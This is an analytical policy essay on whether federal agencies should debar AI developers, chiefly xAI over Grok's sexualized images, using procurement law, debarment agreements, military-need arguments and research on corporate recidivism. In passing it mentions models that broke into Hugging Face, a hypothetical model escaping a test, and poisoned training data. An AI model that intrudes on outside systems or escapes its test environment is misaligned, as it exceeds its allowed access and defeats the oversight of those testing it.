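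The government can run its own tests, as the National Security Agency did, but testers can miss faults they don't think to look for. If someone slipped false material into a model's training data, it might not show in ordinary use. The developer is in the best position to know where the data came from. If officials can't trace the data themselves, as the Biden-era staff reportedly couldn't with Grok, they have to trust the company's account.

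Branch applies this reasoning to xAI's repairs. The company announced new safeguards in January 2026, but testers and reporters kept finding ways around them, particularly on Grok's own website and app. Branch argues that if xAI had not fixed the fault, its public assurances were worth little, and that if it had fixed only part of it, its standards were too low for government work. He doesn't discuss a third possibility, that xAI believed the fix had worked. That would be a failure of skill, which officials could deal with through testing. The case for exclusion is much stronger when a company knowingly gives false assurances.

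The argument from secrecy therefore gives far more weight to deceiving customers, destroying evidence or hiding an accident than to a monopoly or an offensive chatbot. Officials who applied it evenly would look hard at Google, because two judges criticized the company for failing to preserve employees' messages. They would also want to know whether OpenAI and Anthropic left anything important out of their reports on the 2026 intrusions. xAI's record includes Twitter's misuse of phone numbers, a clear example of misleading customers, but Twitter settled that case before Musk bought it.

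### Conduct in the consumer market

xAI's defenders can say that a chatbot built to be provocative tells officials little about a version built for soldiers. Branch's answer is that the same people decided how much risk to accept. Branch (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*, traces the scandal back to August 2024, when Grok's new image tools produced violent and sexual pictures. Six months later, Musk publicly encouraged people to share their "best unhinged NSFW Grok post", and by mid-2025 users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The much larger wave of images came at the end of the year, after more than a year of public examples and the coalition's first letter.

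Branch argues that this history distinguishes a preventable failure from an accident. The distinction matters for national security work because developers discover some faults in every model only after release, and their managers largely decide how to respond. A company that left a known fault in place because fixing it would make the product less popular might do the same when a fix would delay a military contract.

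His evidence varies in quality. He notes that X removed only 14,571 posts in the first half of 2024, while users reported 9 million for child safety. Those six months came before Grok's image tools, and a user's report doesn't establish that a post broke any rule. The sequence of warnings about Grok itself is more persuasive. But the history of one chatbot can't show whether misconduct in one market predicts failure in another, which would take evidence from many companies.

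Branch also answers the objection that allegations are not findings. He writes that suspension "does not presuppose wrongdoing or final conclusions", because an agency can stop using a risky system while it investigates. This is right about a product, since agencies regularly take faulty software offline without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

The reply does not apply to a bar on the company, because the company would lose business across the government and its reputation would suffer. To justify a bar, supporters have to rely on the contracting rules. They could fairly say that a final judgment would take years, during which the military would build its work around the product. The Federal Acquisition Regulation already lets an official act before a court does, and internal documents showing that managers knew about a danger and ignored it might be enough evidence.

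### Which records would be serious enough

Every large developer has something on its record, so a bar needs a dividing line. Branch answers that "governance is not comparative in that sense", meaning that one company's faults do not excuse another's. An agency can set a minimum standard for models and reject any that fall below it, but setting one for companies is much harder.

If officials counted only court rulings, they would exclude Google, which has lost two monopoly cases, but not xAI. If they also counted investigations and lawsuits, they would probably exclude every frontier AI developer. A rule against knowingly taking what belongs to others might exclude Anthropic, which downloaded books from pirate libraries, although it settled the resulting lawsuit without admitting liability.

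The critics have not said what misconduct should disqualify a company. The coalition also made its position harder to defend by writing in its first letter that "no LLM, including Grok, should be trusted" by the government until Congress regulates the technology. An official could reasonably reply that these groups would object to any supplier.

The reasons for barring companies could also support a narrower rule. Officials could exclude a company when the harm was grave, its leaders had specific warning of the risk and chose to accept it, and they have not since convincingly corrected the problem. Debarring officials already weigh most of these factors. xAI might well meet such a test if investigators confirmed the reports about its safety staff and its response to warnings. On the public evidence so far, an official would have a good case for demanding answers from xAI but a weak one for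 debarring it.

### Deterrence and public endorsement

Supporters of exclusion also point to its effect on other companies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told senators in September 2025 that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". When Senator Jacky Rosen read him examples of Grok's antisemitic answers, he agreed that they "obviously aren't truth seeking and accurate". The coalition treated this as an official admission that Grok broke the rules, although he was only responding to her examples and did not describe any review of Grok. Still, if officials announce a severe penalty, accept that a company's conduct falls under it and then extend that company's access, other developers have little reason to take the rule seriously.

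Losing the 42-cent deal would have cost xAI almost no immediate revenue, but it would have cost the company future business, because the agreement lets agencies upgrade to paid Grok subscriptions that meet federal and military security standards (GSA, 2025). Exclusion strongly deters misconduct only when a company expects government work to become valuable, as AI developers now plainly do.

The FAR doesn't allow exclusion as punishment, so an official can't debar xAI as a warning to its competitors, although debarment may have that effect.

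Branch also objects to federal use of Grok whether or not the system works. The federal government is the world's largest technology buyer, he writes, and systems it adopts gain legitimacy elsewhere. By continuing to use Grok, he argues, the government signals to allies whose regulators are investigating it that Washington finds the risk tolerable. That weakens American officials' position when they ask other countries to adopt safety rules.

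This may be true, but it would apply even if Grok never made a mistake on a military network. A contracting officer has no obvious place to consider it, because the officer's job is to judge whether the company can be trusted with one contract. The White House or Congress would be better suited to consider it, because they can decide what kinds of company the country should be seen to support.

### Exceptions for a favored company

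Finally, Branch warns of a "two-tier system" in which well-connected companies get leniency and others get scrutiny. If that happens, keeping a good record will no longer be worth the expense.

There is some evidence that xAI received special treatment. A former contracting official said that the company's 2025 award "came out of nowhere" after the department had been considering other companies for months, according to Senator Warren's office. Musk had recently been a government employee with access to sensitive contracting data. GSA paused its plans for Grok after the antisemitic posts of July 2025, then told staff that the White House wanted it back on the agency's purchasing list, according to Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, which cites a WIRED report. Branch adds that the Department of Energy was trying out Grok at Lawrence Livermore National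 Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons safety, while the department's inventory listed the required testing and impact assessment as still "in-progress".

None of this proves that Musk's connections decided anything. The department wanted several suppliers and gave three other developers the same $200 million ceiling. Senior officials may also have judged the risk differently from their staff. But the department did not publish its reasons, though doing so could have rebutted the suspicion.

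The critics also face the charge that they are politically motivated. Axios (2025) noted that most of the groups behind the first letter oppose many of Trump's policies and were using one of his own orders against Musk's product. Their complaints about climate denial and conservative bias would worry an official who feared that "neutrality" could become a test of opinions. Branch replies that purchasing decisions assess risk and that everyone supports protecting children, though he also uses the scandal to accuse Republicans of insincerity about child safety.

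Government reviewers with no evident stake in the dispute raised overlapping concerns under presidents of both parties, so partisanship is an unlikely explanation for the warnings. Officials could still use a broad power of exclusion against companies they disliked, which gives supporters of a bar reason to want written criteria, published explanations and a right of reply.

A lawsuit in Mississippi illustrates the worry about favored companies. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleges that xAI is illegally running gas turbines to power its data centers. There were 57 turbines by June 2026, up from 18 the summer before. That month the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. The Department of Defense called the data center critical to national security and disclosed that the military had used Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war, according to DiGangi (2026), in *DOJ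 intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*.

In October, xAI told an appeals court that "the American military relies on Grok for targeting operations" in support of the government's request to pause the NAACP's suit over xAI's turbines, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). Eleven days later, the government asked the trial judge to declare that the suit could not continue over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). The judge had not ruled when that report appeared.

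The government mainly argues that the Constitution puts the president in charge of enforcing federal law. That argument would apply to a private suit against any polluter, not just xAI, but the government used it here because the military relies on Grok. If the argument succeeds, a court may never decide in this case whether xAI broke the law, and a contracting officer who later checked the company's record would find only an allegation.

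## The cases for judging present reliability and for putting military need first

People can oppose a bar on xAI, or on any other developer, without defending its record. Some think officials should ask only whether the company is reliable now, which is how US debarment practice already works. Others, including the current leaders of the Department of Defense, think the military's need for the newest models should come first.

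### Protecting the government without punishing the company

The case for judging present reliability starts from the purpose of exclusion, which is to protect the government, as a customer, from being cheated or let down in the future. Punishment is the job of prosecutors and courts, which work under stricter rules of evidence. A debarring official can shut a company out of contracts with every federal agency on a finding that it more likely than not did wrong. *A Long Overdue Update* (2025), a guide for contractors by the lawyer Kara Sacilotto, notes that people have called exclusion a "death knell". If the company has already put things right, the government loses a bidder by excluding it and gains no protection.

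Courts can enforce this limit. According to *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*, a 2015 overview by the Congressional Research Service, a federal judge could overturn a debarment that an official imposed as punishment. An agency may also act unlawfully if it excludes a company over facts it already knew when it found the company fit for a contract. If a contracting officer gave Larkfield, the fictional developer, an ordinary contract knowing about its settlement with a state, the agency would struggle to debar Larkfield over that settlement alone.

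Congress has sometimes chosen punishment instead. The overview lists more than a dozen laws that require or allow exclusion for particular violations, often giving officials little discretion. A builder that underpays workers on a federal project loses its eligibility across the government for three years, with no provision for a waiver. None of the listed laws concerns privacy, copyright or the deception of ordinary consumers, where most of the AI developers' legal trouble lies. The Clean Air Act, which is on the list, excludes a company only after a criminal conviction, and only for the facility involved. The NAACP's suit over xAI's gas turbines is a civil case, so even a complete victory would not trigger that exclusion. People who want to use exclusion to punish AI developers would do better to ask Congress for a new law than to ask a debarring official.

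### What the approach rewards

Officials judge the company as it is today, so a company in trouble does best by changing quickly. Sacilotto advises contractors to approach the debarring official before the official approaches them, because "bad news does not get better with age". The company should find the causes itself and start fixing them before it goes to the official, who won't tell it how to fix the problem. Disciplining the people responsible also helps under the 17 factors.

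The guide advises caution about disputing the facts. Debarring officials generally act on referrals instead of investigating, so someone has usually found evidence of wrongdoing before a case reaches them. Formal hearings are uncommon, and most cases are decided on a written submission and a few meetings.

These incentives suit the accidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, because a developer that expects credit for reporting has a reason to call the government early. But they also push companies with a good defense to admit misconduct, since a year without new contracts may cost more than an admission. An admission made to keep contracts is therefore weaker evidence of guilt than it looks.

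The approach also considers past conduct. Seven of the 17 factors date from January 2025, and one of those seven is any pattern of wrongdoing, so a history of similar offenses is now a reason to doubt a company's latest promise of reform.

### An administrative agreement in practice

Officials applied this thinking to a grave case in BP's agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges, including obstructing Congress by misleading it about how much oil was escaping. The EPA suspended BP from new federal contracts that month, citing a lack of business integrity.

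BP sued to overturn the exclusion, and the two sides settled in March 2014. The EPA lifted the exclusion, and BP accepted five years of conditions on its ethics program, corporate governance and operational safety. BP had to hire an EPA-approved independent auditor to review its compliance and report every year. The EPA kept the power to act if BP broke the terms.

The criminal case had already punished BP, with about $4 billion in fines and other payments. The agreement with the EPA dealt with whether agencies could rely on BP in the future. The company's offenses included dishonesty about an accident, which is the kind of misconduct that should worry a defense agency most, but the EPA judged that supervision could manage the risk.

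Five years is longer than usual. Sacilotto says that these agreements typically last three years, although the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) leaves the terms open, and that many of them share the same features:

- The company acknowledges that the government had cause to exclude it.
- It improves its ethics training and policies, and has a chief compliance officer.
- It gives the agency access to its records and employees.
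- It often pays for an independent monitor, who reports to the agency. The company can't use attorney-client privilege to keep the monitor's work secret.
- It gives up its claims against the government, while the government keeps its claims against the company.
- It accepts that the agency is relying on what it has said, and that the agency can undo the deal if those statements prove false.

In an agreement over its late report of overbilling, Larkfield would probably acknowledge that it should have spoken up sooner, add new billing checks, and accept a monitor who reads its invoices. A debarring official with broader concerns could try to negotiate more. For example, Larkfield might promise to report within three days any model that escapes from a test, and to let the monitor compare each report with the company's internal logs. That would give the government a way to check the company's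 candor, which few ordinary contracts provide.

### Whether a company can stage its reform

A company can do everything on this list without changing much. It can dismiss a few junior employees, hire a compliance officer with no real authority and put its staff through an online course. The official who judges the result usually has documents that the company's lawyers wrote and few staff to verify them.

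Defenders of the practice can reply that it is harder to fake reform for three years than for one meeting. The monitor can talk to employees, and a company that lies in its submission risks prosecution as well as exclusion. This reply is good when there is an independent monitor. But the company pays the monitor, and large contractors with established ethics programs can sometimes negotiate to report on their own progress instead. The public also has little chance to check, because agencies must post the agreements online but, according to Sacilotto, finding them takes a roundabout search.

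The objection is more serious when a company's leaders caused the problem. New training can correct a billing department that didn't know the rules, but a founder who chose to release a product with weak safeguards also chooses how much authority the new compliance officer will have. Officials often lift an exclusion after a responsible company buys the offender, since the people who made the bad decisions no longer control it. By that reasoning, SpaceX's purchase of xAI wouldn't count for much, because Elon Musk ran both companies.

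An official who took reform seriously would ask a developer for evidence that required a sacrifice, such as a delayed release or a safety team that overruled an executive and kept its budget. A developer without such evidence has mostly offered promises.

### Testing the model and leaving the company's history aside

Officials could go further and, instead of judging the company, test the model, check the security of the network it runs on, and approve or reject the model on the results. The department comes close to this when it approves products for its own networks. For example, it approved ChatGPT the month after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

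Testing has advantages over reading a company's legal history. It gives direct evidence about the product that soldiers will use, and officials can hold every developer to the same standard without having to weigh settlements against convictions. It can also catch a dangerous fault in a product whose developer has a clean record. The National Security Agency's 2024 review reportedly found security concerns with Grok that no court file would have revealed. And if agencies wrote down the results, an official would find it harder to favor a friend or exclude an enemy.

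Present reliability is hard to judge because models change faster than officials can test them. The department wants new models within 30 days of their public release. Tucker reported that ChatGPT's testing took months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in January that Grok would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, that month, but Vincent reported that it arrived on August 31. By the time a slow review ends, the developer may well have replaced the version that officials examined. Officials must then either test the new version or trust the developer's account of what has changed.

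More fundamentally, no test of a model can show what its developer will do when something goes wrong. Suppose Larkfield discovers that an intruder has copied its military model, or that someone slipped false material into the training data. The department needs Larkfield to call the same day, before its lawyers have worked out who is to blame. The best evidence of whether it will call is whom it told about earlier incidents, how soon, and what it left out. Even the careful, late report in Larkfield's overbilling case would be better evidence than a high score on a security test.

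Congress has also looked beyond the finished product. According to Inside Government Contracts, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 calls for a security framework for certain AI systems and a framework on ethical principles that covers how models are developed as well as how the department buys them. Inside Government Contracts expects the department to carry out both in a way that favors speed.

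Tests are therefore a good substitute for a company's history in judging whether a model works, and in judging many questions of security, but officials can learn almost nothing from them about the company's candor. An agency could reasonably ignore most of a developer's record, provided it still examined how the developer had reported its own failures.

### Putting military need first

The Pentagon's leaders instead give priority to speed. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future. Hegseth, who signed the strategy, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what its makers and users intend.

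The strategy names two primary criteria for buying models. One is the vendor's ability to deliver its latest model within 30 days of public release. The other is a benchmark of "model objectivity", meant to keep out what the memo calls ideological tuning. Neither concerns a company's past conduct. The strategy also lists testing, certification and contracting among the "blockers" that officials must remove, and tells them to weigh risks "as if we were at war". This conflicts with relying on thorough testing instead of a company's record.

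Hegseth repeated the message three days later at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. He said the department now treated barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Slams Risk-Averse Defense Culture in Starbase Visit* (2026) reported that he also thanked Musk and announced that Grok would join the department's networks, despite a global backlash over its sexualized images.

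#### Why delay might be the greater danger

The argument depends partly on how far behind the military already is in using AI. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has said the department historically deployed too little AI. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do work that took four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, and much of the gap came from missing features on the government's portal. Still, if the difference is anything like that large, spending a year investigating a supplier would slow the military's work in a way that no integrity record shows, while rival militaries went on using the best models they could get.

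Few companies could replace a barred supplier. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in a court declaration in June 2026 that only four proprietary models were good enough to support national security work. He counted three, including Grok, as suitable for critical missions on Secret and Top Secret networks. A strict rule could therefore remove a third of the choices for those missions, a much greater loss than a ministry faces when it drops an office furniture supplier with a bad record.

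Supporters of putting military need first can also appeal to democracy. Toh and Mullins (2026) report in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that Michael said of the dispute with Anthropic that nobody could leave "the rules and the policies of the United States military" to one company. He was talking about limits that a supplier had written into its terms, but supporters can extend the point to exclusion. Voters choose the president and can remove him, but they don't choose the career official who signs a debarment or the regulator whose open case might hold up a purchase. On this view, the decision to accept a risk for the country's defense belongs with the elected government.

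The law already reflects part of the case for putting military need first. An agency head may buy from an excluded company for a compelling reason, and the Clean Air Act lets the president waive an exclusion when the country's paramount interests require it. Few people would want an air defense unit to go without a working radar because the radar's maker had broken an environmental law. It is harder to decide who must show that the need is real.

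#### When officials can claim need for almost anything

The turbine lawsuit shows how far the argument for putting military need first can extend. The Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) asked a court to dismiss the NAACP's case against xAI. The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 per day of violation and an order stopping the turbines until xAI has permits. xAI has a defense on the merits, because Mississippi's regulator had decided that the turbines didn't need those permits. But the government's case for dismissal did not depend on that decision, and it objected to the suit partly on the grounds that the military relies on Grok.

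Military need had thus become a reason to stop a court from deciding whether a supplier had polluted the air. The same argument could be made against a privacy case, a labor dispute or a fraud investigation, since any large penalty might distract a supplier or drain its funds. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, accused the government of trying to shield xAI from accountability, according to Mississippi Free Press' *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*.

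Stanley's evidence is weaker than his conclusion requires. He said that Grok, working through the Maven Smart System, had helped US forces send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. Those figures show speed, but not whether the targets were the right ones or how another model would have done the same job. His count of four suitable models supports his case because the number is small, but it also means that three alternatives to Grok exist. However, he said that the government's version of Grok had features no other frontier model offered, and that losing computing power would severely affect many of the department's tools.

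The department's other statements make it hard to argue that any one model is indispensable. The Department of Justice's filing quotes a presidential memorandum of June 2026 that criticizes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Three months later, according to Vincent, Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, no matter which company made the model, because the leading company changes every month. He also said that most classified work had already moved off Claude. If that is right, the military can replace a leading model within months when its leaders want to. Toh and Mullins doubt that the move has gone so smoothly, and wrote in October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

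Someone who puts military need first could answer that a planned move away from one supplier is much easier than losing another overnight because a judge has shut off its power. That is a fair reason for a court to phase in an order, or to let the turbines run while xAI applies for permits, but not to leave the legal question undecided.

The court has not accepted the government's argument so far. A federal judge refused its request to dismiss the case (*Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, 2026). xAI's own attempt also failed (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026), and the case was going ahead in early November. The NAACP could contest the claim of need because it was already in court. When officials make the same claim inside the Pentagon to justify a purchase, usually nobody is there to contest it.

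Those who put military need first can argue that elections and Congress provide the check, but voters can judge a decision only if they know about it. Senator Elizabeth Warren was still asking for the terms of the classified AI deals two months after the department announced them. The Clean Air Act's waiver fits the democratic argument better, because the president must make the finding and notify Congress. A similar rule for AI suppliers with serious records of misconduct would leave the final choice with elected leaders and make them formally responsible for it.

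To be useful, such a notice would need to name the task, describe how the other approved models had performed on it, estimate how long a replacement would take, and list the safeguards that would apply in the meantime. Stanley's public declaration covers the task reasonably well but includes almost nothing on the rest. Some of this information may be classified, but Congress could receive it in secret.

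## Whether past misconduct predicts failures in national security work

Supporters of a bar assume that a company that has broken the law is more likely to fail the military later, while opponents think an old violation is a poor guide to how the company will perform on its next contract. Officials need to know whether companies that break a law tend to break it again, and whether misconduct in one field, such as privacy or wages, goes along with failure in another, such as protecting secrets or reporting honestly. Researchers have mostly studied builders, shipyards, banks and other established businesses. Nobody seems to have measured whether a company's legal record predicts leaks of classified information, so officials have to reason from these less similar cases.

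### Whether companies repeat their misconduct

The most commonly cited figure comes from the Justice Department. In 2022 Lisa Monaco, then its second-ranking official, said that 10 to 20 percent of corporate criminal resolutions, which are usually guilty pleas or negotiated agreements, involved repeat offenders, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Monaco Memo Reverberates in SEC Approach to Recidivism* (2022). Public Citizen's *Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record Low* puts the share at 15 percent for the department's leniency agreements with large corporations.

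These figures measure the share of current cases in which the company had an earlier case, not the chance that an offender will offend again. Suppose prosecutors resolve 100 cases in a year and 15 involve repeat offenders. Those 15 are 10% of past offenders if 150 companies had an earlier case, but only 1% if 1,500 did.

The figures still suggest that an earlier criminal case helps predict another. Prosecutors bring criminal cases against a tiny fraction of American companies, so a company with an earlier case is far more likely to face a new one than a company picked at random. But much of that difference could be due to size. A bank with 200,000 employees in a heavily policed industry has many more chances to break the law, and to get caught, than a small firm. The earlier case may also have been about something different, since the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the figure as covering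 any company that has "previously had a resolution".

*Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) examines what US public companies did after settling federal criminal cases between 2003 and 2018. It compares those that pleaded guilty with those that signed deferred or non-prosecution agreements, which usually require reforms and often an outside monitor.

The results are mixed. Companies that signed agreements were less likely than those that pleaded guilty to be prosecuted again or to face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission over their accounts, but more likely to violate federal, state or local regulations afterward. Among companies prosecuted for financial crimes, both groups became more likely to have to correct their published accounts, and those that pleaded guilty had more weaknesses in their internal controls.

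Prosecutors choose which companies get agreements, and may pick those that already look likely to reform. A company can also reoffend without appearing in the data, because prosecutors may not bring a second case. Even so, the results don't seem to show either that companies reliably reform or that they never do.

Shirley also describes work by Gallo and colleagues, who found that companies had fewer regulatory violations while an outside monitor was watching them, but that violations increased once probation ended. A clean record during an administrative agreement may likewise be an effect of monitoring.

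Government supervision seems to improve companies' conduct while it lasts. *Government Contracting and Wage Compliance* found that US firms underpaid their workers less after they won government contracts, partly because their internal controls improved. The improvement was greater where the government could monitor them more. A company's conduct before it wins a government contract may therefore be a poor guide to its conduct afterward, if the government monitors it.

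### Whether misconduct in one field carries over to another

Most of an AI developer's record concerns ordinary consumers or copyright owners, so whether misconduct in one field predicts failures in another matters more to this debate than whether companies repeat the same misconduct. Two reports from the Center for American Progress Action Fund, a left-leaning advocacy group, come closest to testing for a link between fields.

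Walter and Madland (2013), in *At Our Expense*, examined the companies that received the 50 largest workplace safety penalties and the 50 largest back-pay assessments of fiscal years 2005 through 2009. Of these companies, 28 held federal contracts afterward, and seven of the 28 (25 percent) later had significant problems on government work, such as overcharging or failing to train guards properly. Walter, Vijay and Wall (2022), in *Federal Contractors Are Violating Workers’ Rights and Harming the U.S. Government*, did a similar analysis of 49 contractors that a Senate committee had identified as major violators and found significant problems at 14 of them (29 percent).

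Neither report can say whether 25 or 29 percent is high. That would require the same count for contractors with clean records, and the government doesn't publish its performance ratings. The reports also have three other weaknesses:

- Many of the companies are huge. Lockheed Martin, one of the seven in the 2013 report, received about $170.7 billion in federal contracts from fiscal year 2009 to 2013. A company with that much work will almost certainly have some trouble with some of it.
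- The 2022 report counts some problems that have little to do with performing a contract. One is a settlement over claims that a shipyard failed to file reports on toxic chemicals.
- Some of the "later" problems began before the labor violation. The overbilling that Huntington Ingalls paid to settle allegedly started in 2003, while the Senate committee's list covers penalties from 2007 to 2012.

The reports could also be too low, since their authors could find only problems that had become public.

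In 2010, two members of the House asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine the connection between labor violations and cost overruns. According to Government Executive's *Labor law violators raking in federal contracts* (2010), GAO didn't do so, and an official there said that some of the data was unavailable or had limited relevance. The records were still poor ten years later, when GAO's *Defense Contractors* (2020) reported that about 43 percent of the safety inspections that had found willful or repeated violations lacked the identification number needed to match them to a contractor.

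A 2003 survey of New York City construction contractors, which both advocacy reports cite, compared contractors with and without workplace violations. Those with violations were more than five times as likely to get a low performance rating. This is a strong result, but construction may be a special case. A builder who hires untrained workers and underpays them is likely to both break wage law and pour bad concrete. It is less clear why a company that copies books without permission would also mishandle a classified server.

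Companies that commit misconduct in one field do seem to commit it in related fields too. The Senate HELP Committee found that 35 of the 49 contractors it examined had violated both wage and safety laws. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2010) examined 15 contractors with labor violations and found that several had also broken environmental rules or billed public health programs fraudulently. But both groups were chosen for their bad records, and company size also plays a part. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Congressionally Mandated Study on Contractor Debarments for Violations of U.S. Labor Laws* (2022) found that apparent affiliates of four of the ten largest defense contractors were repeat or willful violators of federal wage law.

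#### What agencies do about accused companies

Economists have also used agencies' decisions to end contracts as evidence. In *Corporate Labor Misconduct and Government Contract Termination for Convenience*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a large sample of contracts that the government ended early "for convenience", which it may do whenever that serves its interest, without showing that the contractor failed. Companies penalized for serious labor misconduct were more likely to lose contracts this way in the following year. The researchers found no such link for environmental violations or financial misconduct, including accounting fraud.

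The effect of labor violations was stronger when the company was in the news and when other suppliers were competing for the work. Officials may have been dropping companies because they had become embarrassing and were easy to replace, rather than because of bad work. The lack of a similar effect for fraud doesn't show that fraud is harmless, because agencies have other ways to deal with a dishonest contractor.

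*Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) followed companies that whistleblowers had accused of defrauding the government. Agencies did not cut the total value of their contracts with these companies, but they replaced about 14 percent of their cost-plus contracts with fixed-price contracts, which are easier to monitor. Under a cost-plus contract, the government reimburses a contractor's costs and adds a fee. I think these changes suggest that officials still believed the companies could do the work but wanted to give them less room to pad their bills. The study doesn't establish whether the officials were right.

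#### A wage case and a defense network

The case of Computer Sciences Corporation, a technology contractor in the 2022 report, shows how hard it is to use a company's record in practice. The company had to pay $1.45 million in back wages in a case that ended in 2007. In 2015 it paid $1.35 million to settle government allegations that a subcontractor had knowingly used people without security clearances between 2008 and 2013. The allegations concerned work on software for managing the Defense Department's global telecommunications network. Computer Sciences said it was as much a victim of the subcontractor as the government was.

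Although the wage case came first, as an advocate of a bar could point out, the unpaid wages would not have led an official in 2008 to look at who was working for a subcontractor. The company also had billions of dollars' worth of other contracts in which something could go wrong.

### Microsoft and the stolen key

Microsoft is the closest case to the AI developers, because it is one of them and its failure involved government secrets held on its systems. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

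The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how hackers got into the email accounts. The board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyberattacks. When someone signs in to an email account, Microsoft's system issues a digital token that proves who they are, and stamps it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained one of these keys, so they could make their own tokens. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's system let it open government and business accounts too.

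Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but after a large outage that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it had not finished building a system to replace them automatically. Other major cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected the attack. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, through an alert that the department's own staff had written. The alert used activity logs available only to customers who paid for a premium license.

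The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate and requires an overhaul".

The board also criticized what Microsoft told the public. In a September 2023 post, the company gave a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. It soon realized it had no evidence for an important part of that account, and in November it admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate. It did not correct the post until March 12, 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft had told the board the errors were "not material", but the board disagreed because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause couldn't properly judge their own risk.

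#### What its record would have told an official

The main legal cases on Microsoft's record around that time involved bribery in Hungary, sanctions violations and children's data. None involved how the company protected its keys, so an official who studied all three would have had no particular reason to expect the intrusion.

There were better warnings than Microsoft's legal record. The board notes that hackers had gone after the same kind of secrets at other companies in 2009 and 2011, and that Microsoft's competitors had redesigned their systems in response. Asking in 2022 how old Microsoft's signing keys were would have revealed more about the risk than reading every settlement.

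The 2023 failure was, however, a reasonable guide to what came next. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers the US government has linked to Russian intelligence had entered its corporate email, and it later said they had also reached some of its source code. The board listed that attack among its reasons for concern, though it did not investigate it.

Microsoft then promised to change. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, and the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. The review board was best placed to check whether these changes worked, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

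Two problems at Microsoft came to light in July 2025. Hackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to China, exploited flaws in its SharePoint software that an earlier patch had not fully closed. Every large software company has flaws in its products, so this is relatively weak evidence for an official assessing the company. The other was more serious for a defense supplier. ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the skill to tell whether the commands were safe. In August, ProPublica reported that a security plan Microsoft had given the department did not mention the engineers in China. Microsoft said it had stopped using them for this work.

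That arrangement resembles the uncorrected blog post, since in both cases Microsoft's account left out something its customers would have wanted to know. The arrangement began before the board's report, so it doesn't show that Microsoft's reforms had failed. Nobody has publicly linked it to a theft of military data.

The department kept buying from Microsoft, which was on its May 2026 list for classified AI work. This fits the pattern Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found, in which agencies keep the supplier.

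Microsoft's past failures of security and candor were much more useful warnings than its violations of unrelated laws. But one case can't establish a rule, particularly a case that attracted attention because the failure was so bad.

### Why a weak warning sign misfires

Even if a company's record helps predict serious failures, excluding companies on that basis can be a bad mistake when such failures are rare. An example with invented numbers shows why.

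Suppose the government has 1,000 suppliers with access to sensitive systems, and 20 of them will have a serious security failure in the next five years. Officials exclude every company with serious misconduct of any kind on its record. Suppose this rule excludes 60 percent of the companies that will fail. It also excludes 20 percent of those that won't, because many sound companies have an old settlement or judgment.

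| | Will fail | Won't fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious record (excluded) | 12 | 196 | 208 |
| No serious record (kept) | 8 | 784 | 792 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A company's record helps predict failure in this example. An excluded company has a 5.8 percent chance of failing, nearly six times the 1 percent chance for the others. That is about as strong as the link in the New York construction survey. But 196 of the 208 excluded companies, or 94 percent, would not have failed. The government has lost about 16 sound suppliers for each failure it prevented, and 8 failures will still happen among the companies it did not exclude.

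A much better, narrower rule would exclude only companies that have already had a serious security failure or misled customers about one. It might exclude 40 percent of the companies that will fail and 2 percent of the rest, or 8 companies correctly and about 20 wrongly. Compared with the broad rule, it would miss 4 more failures but keep about 176 more sound suppliers.

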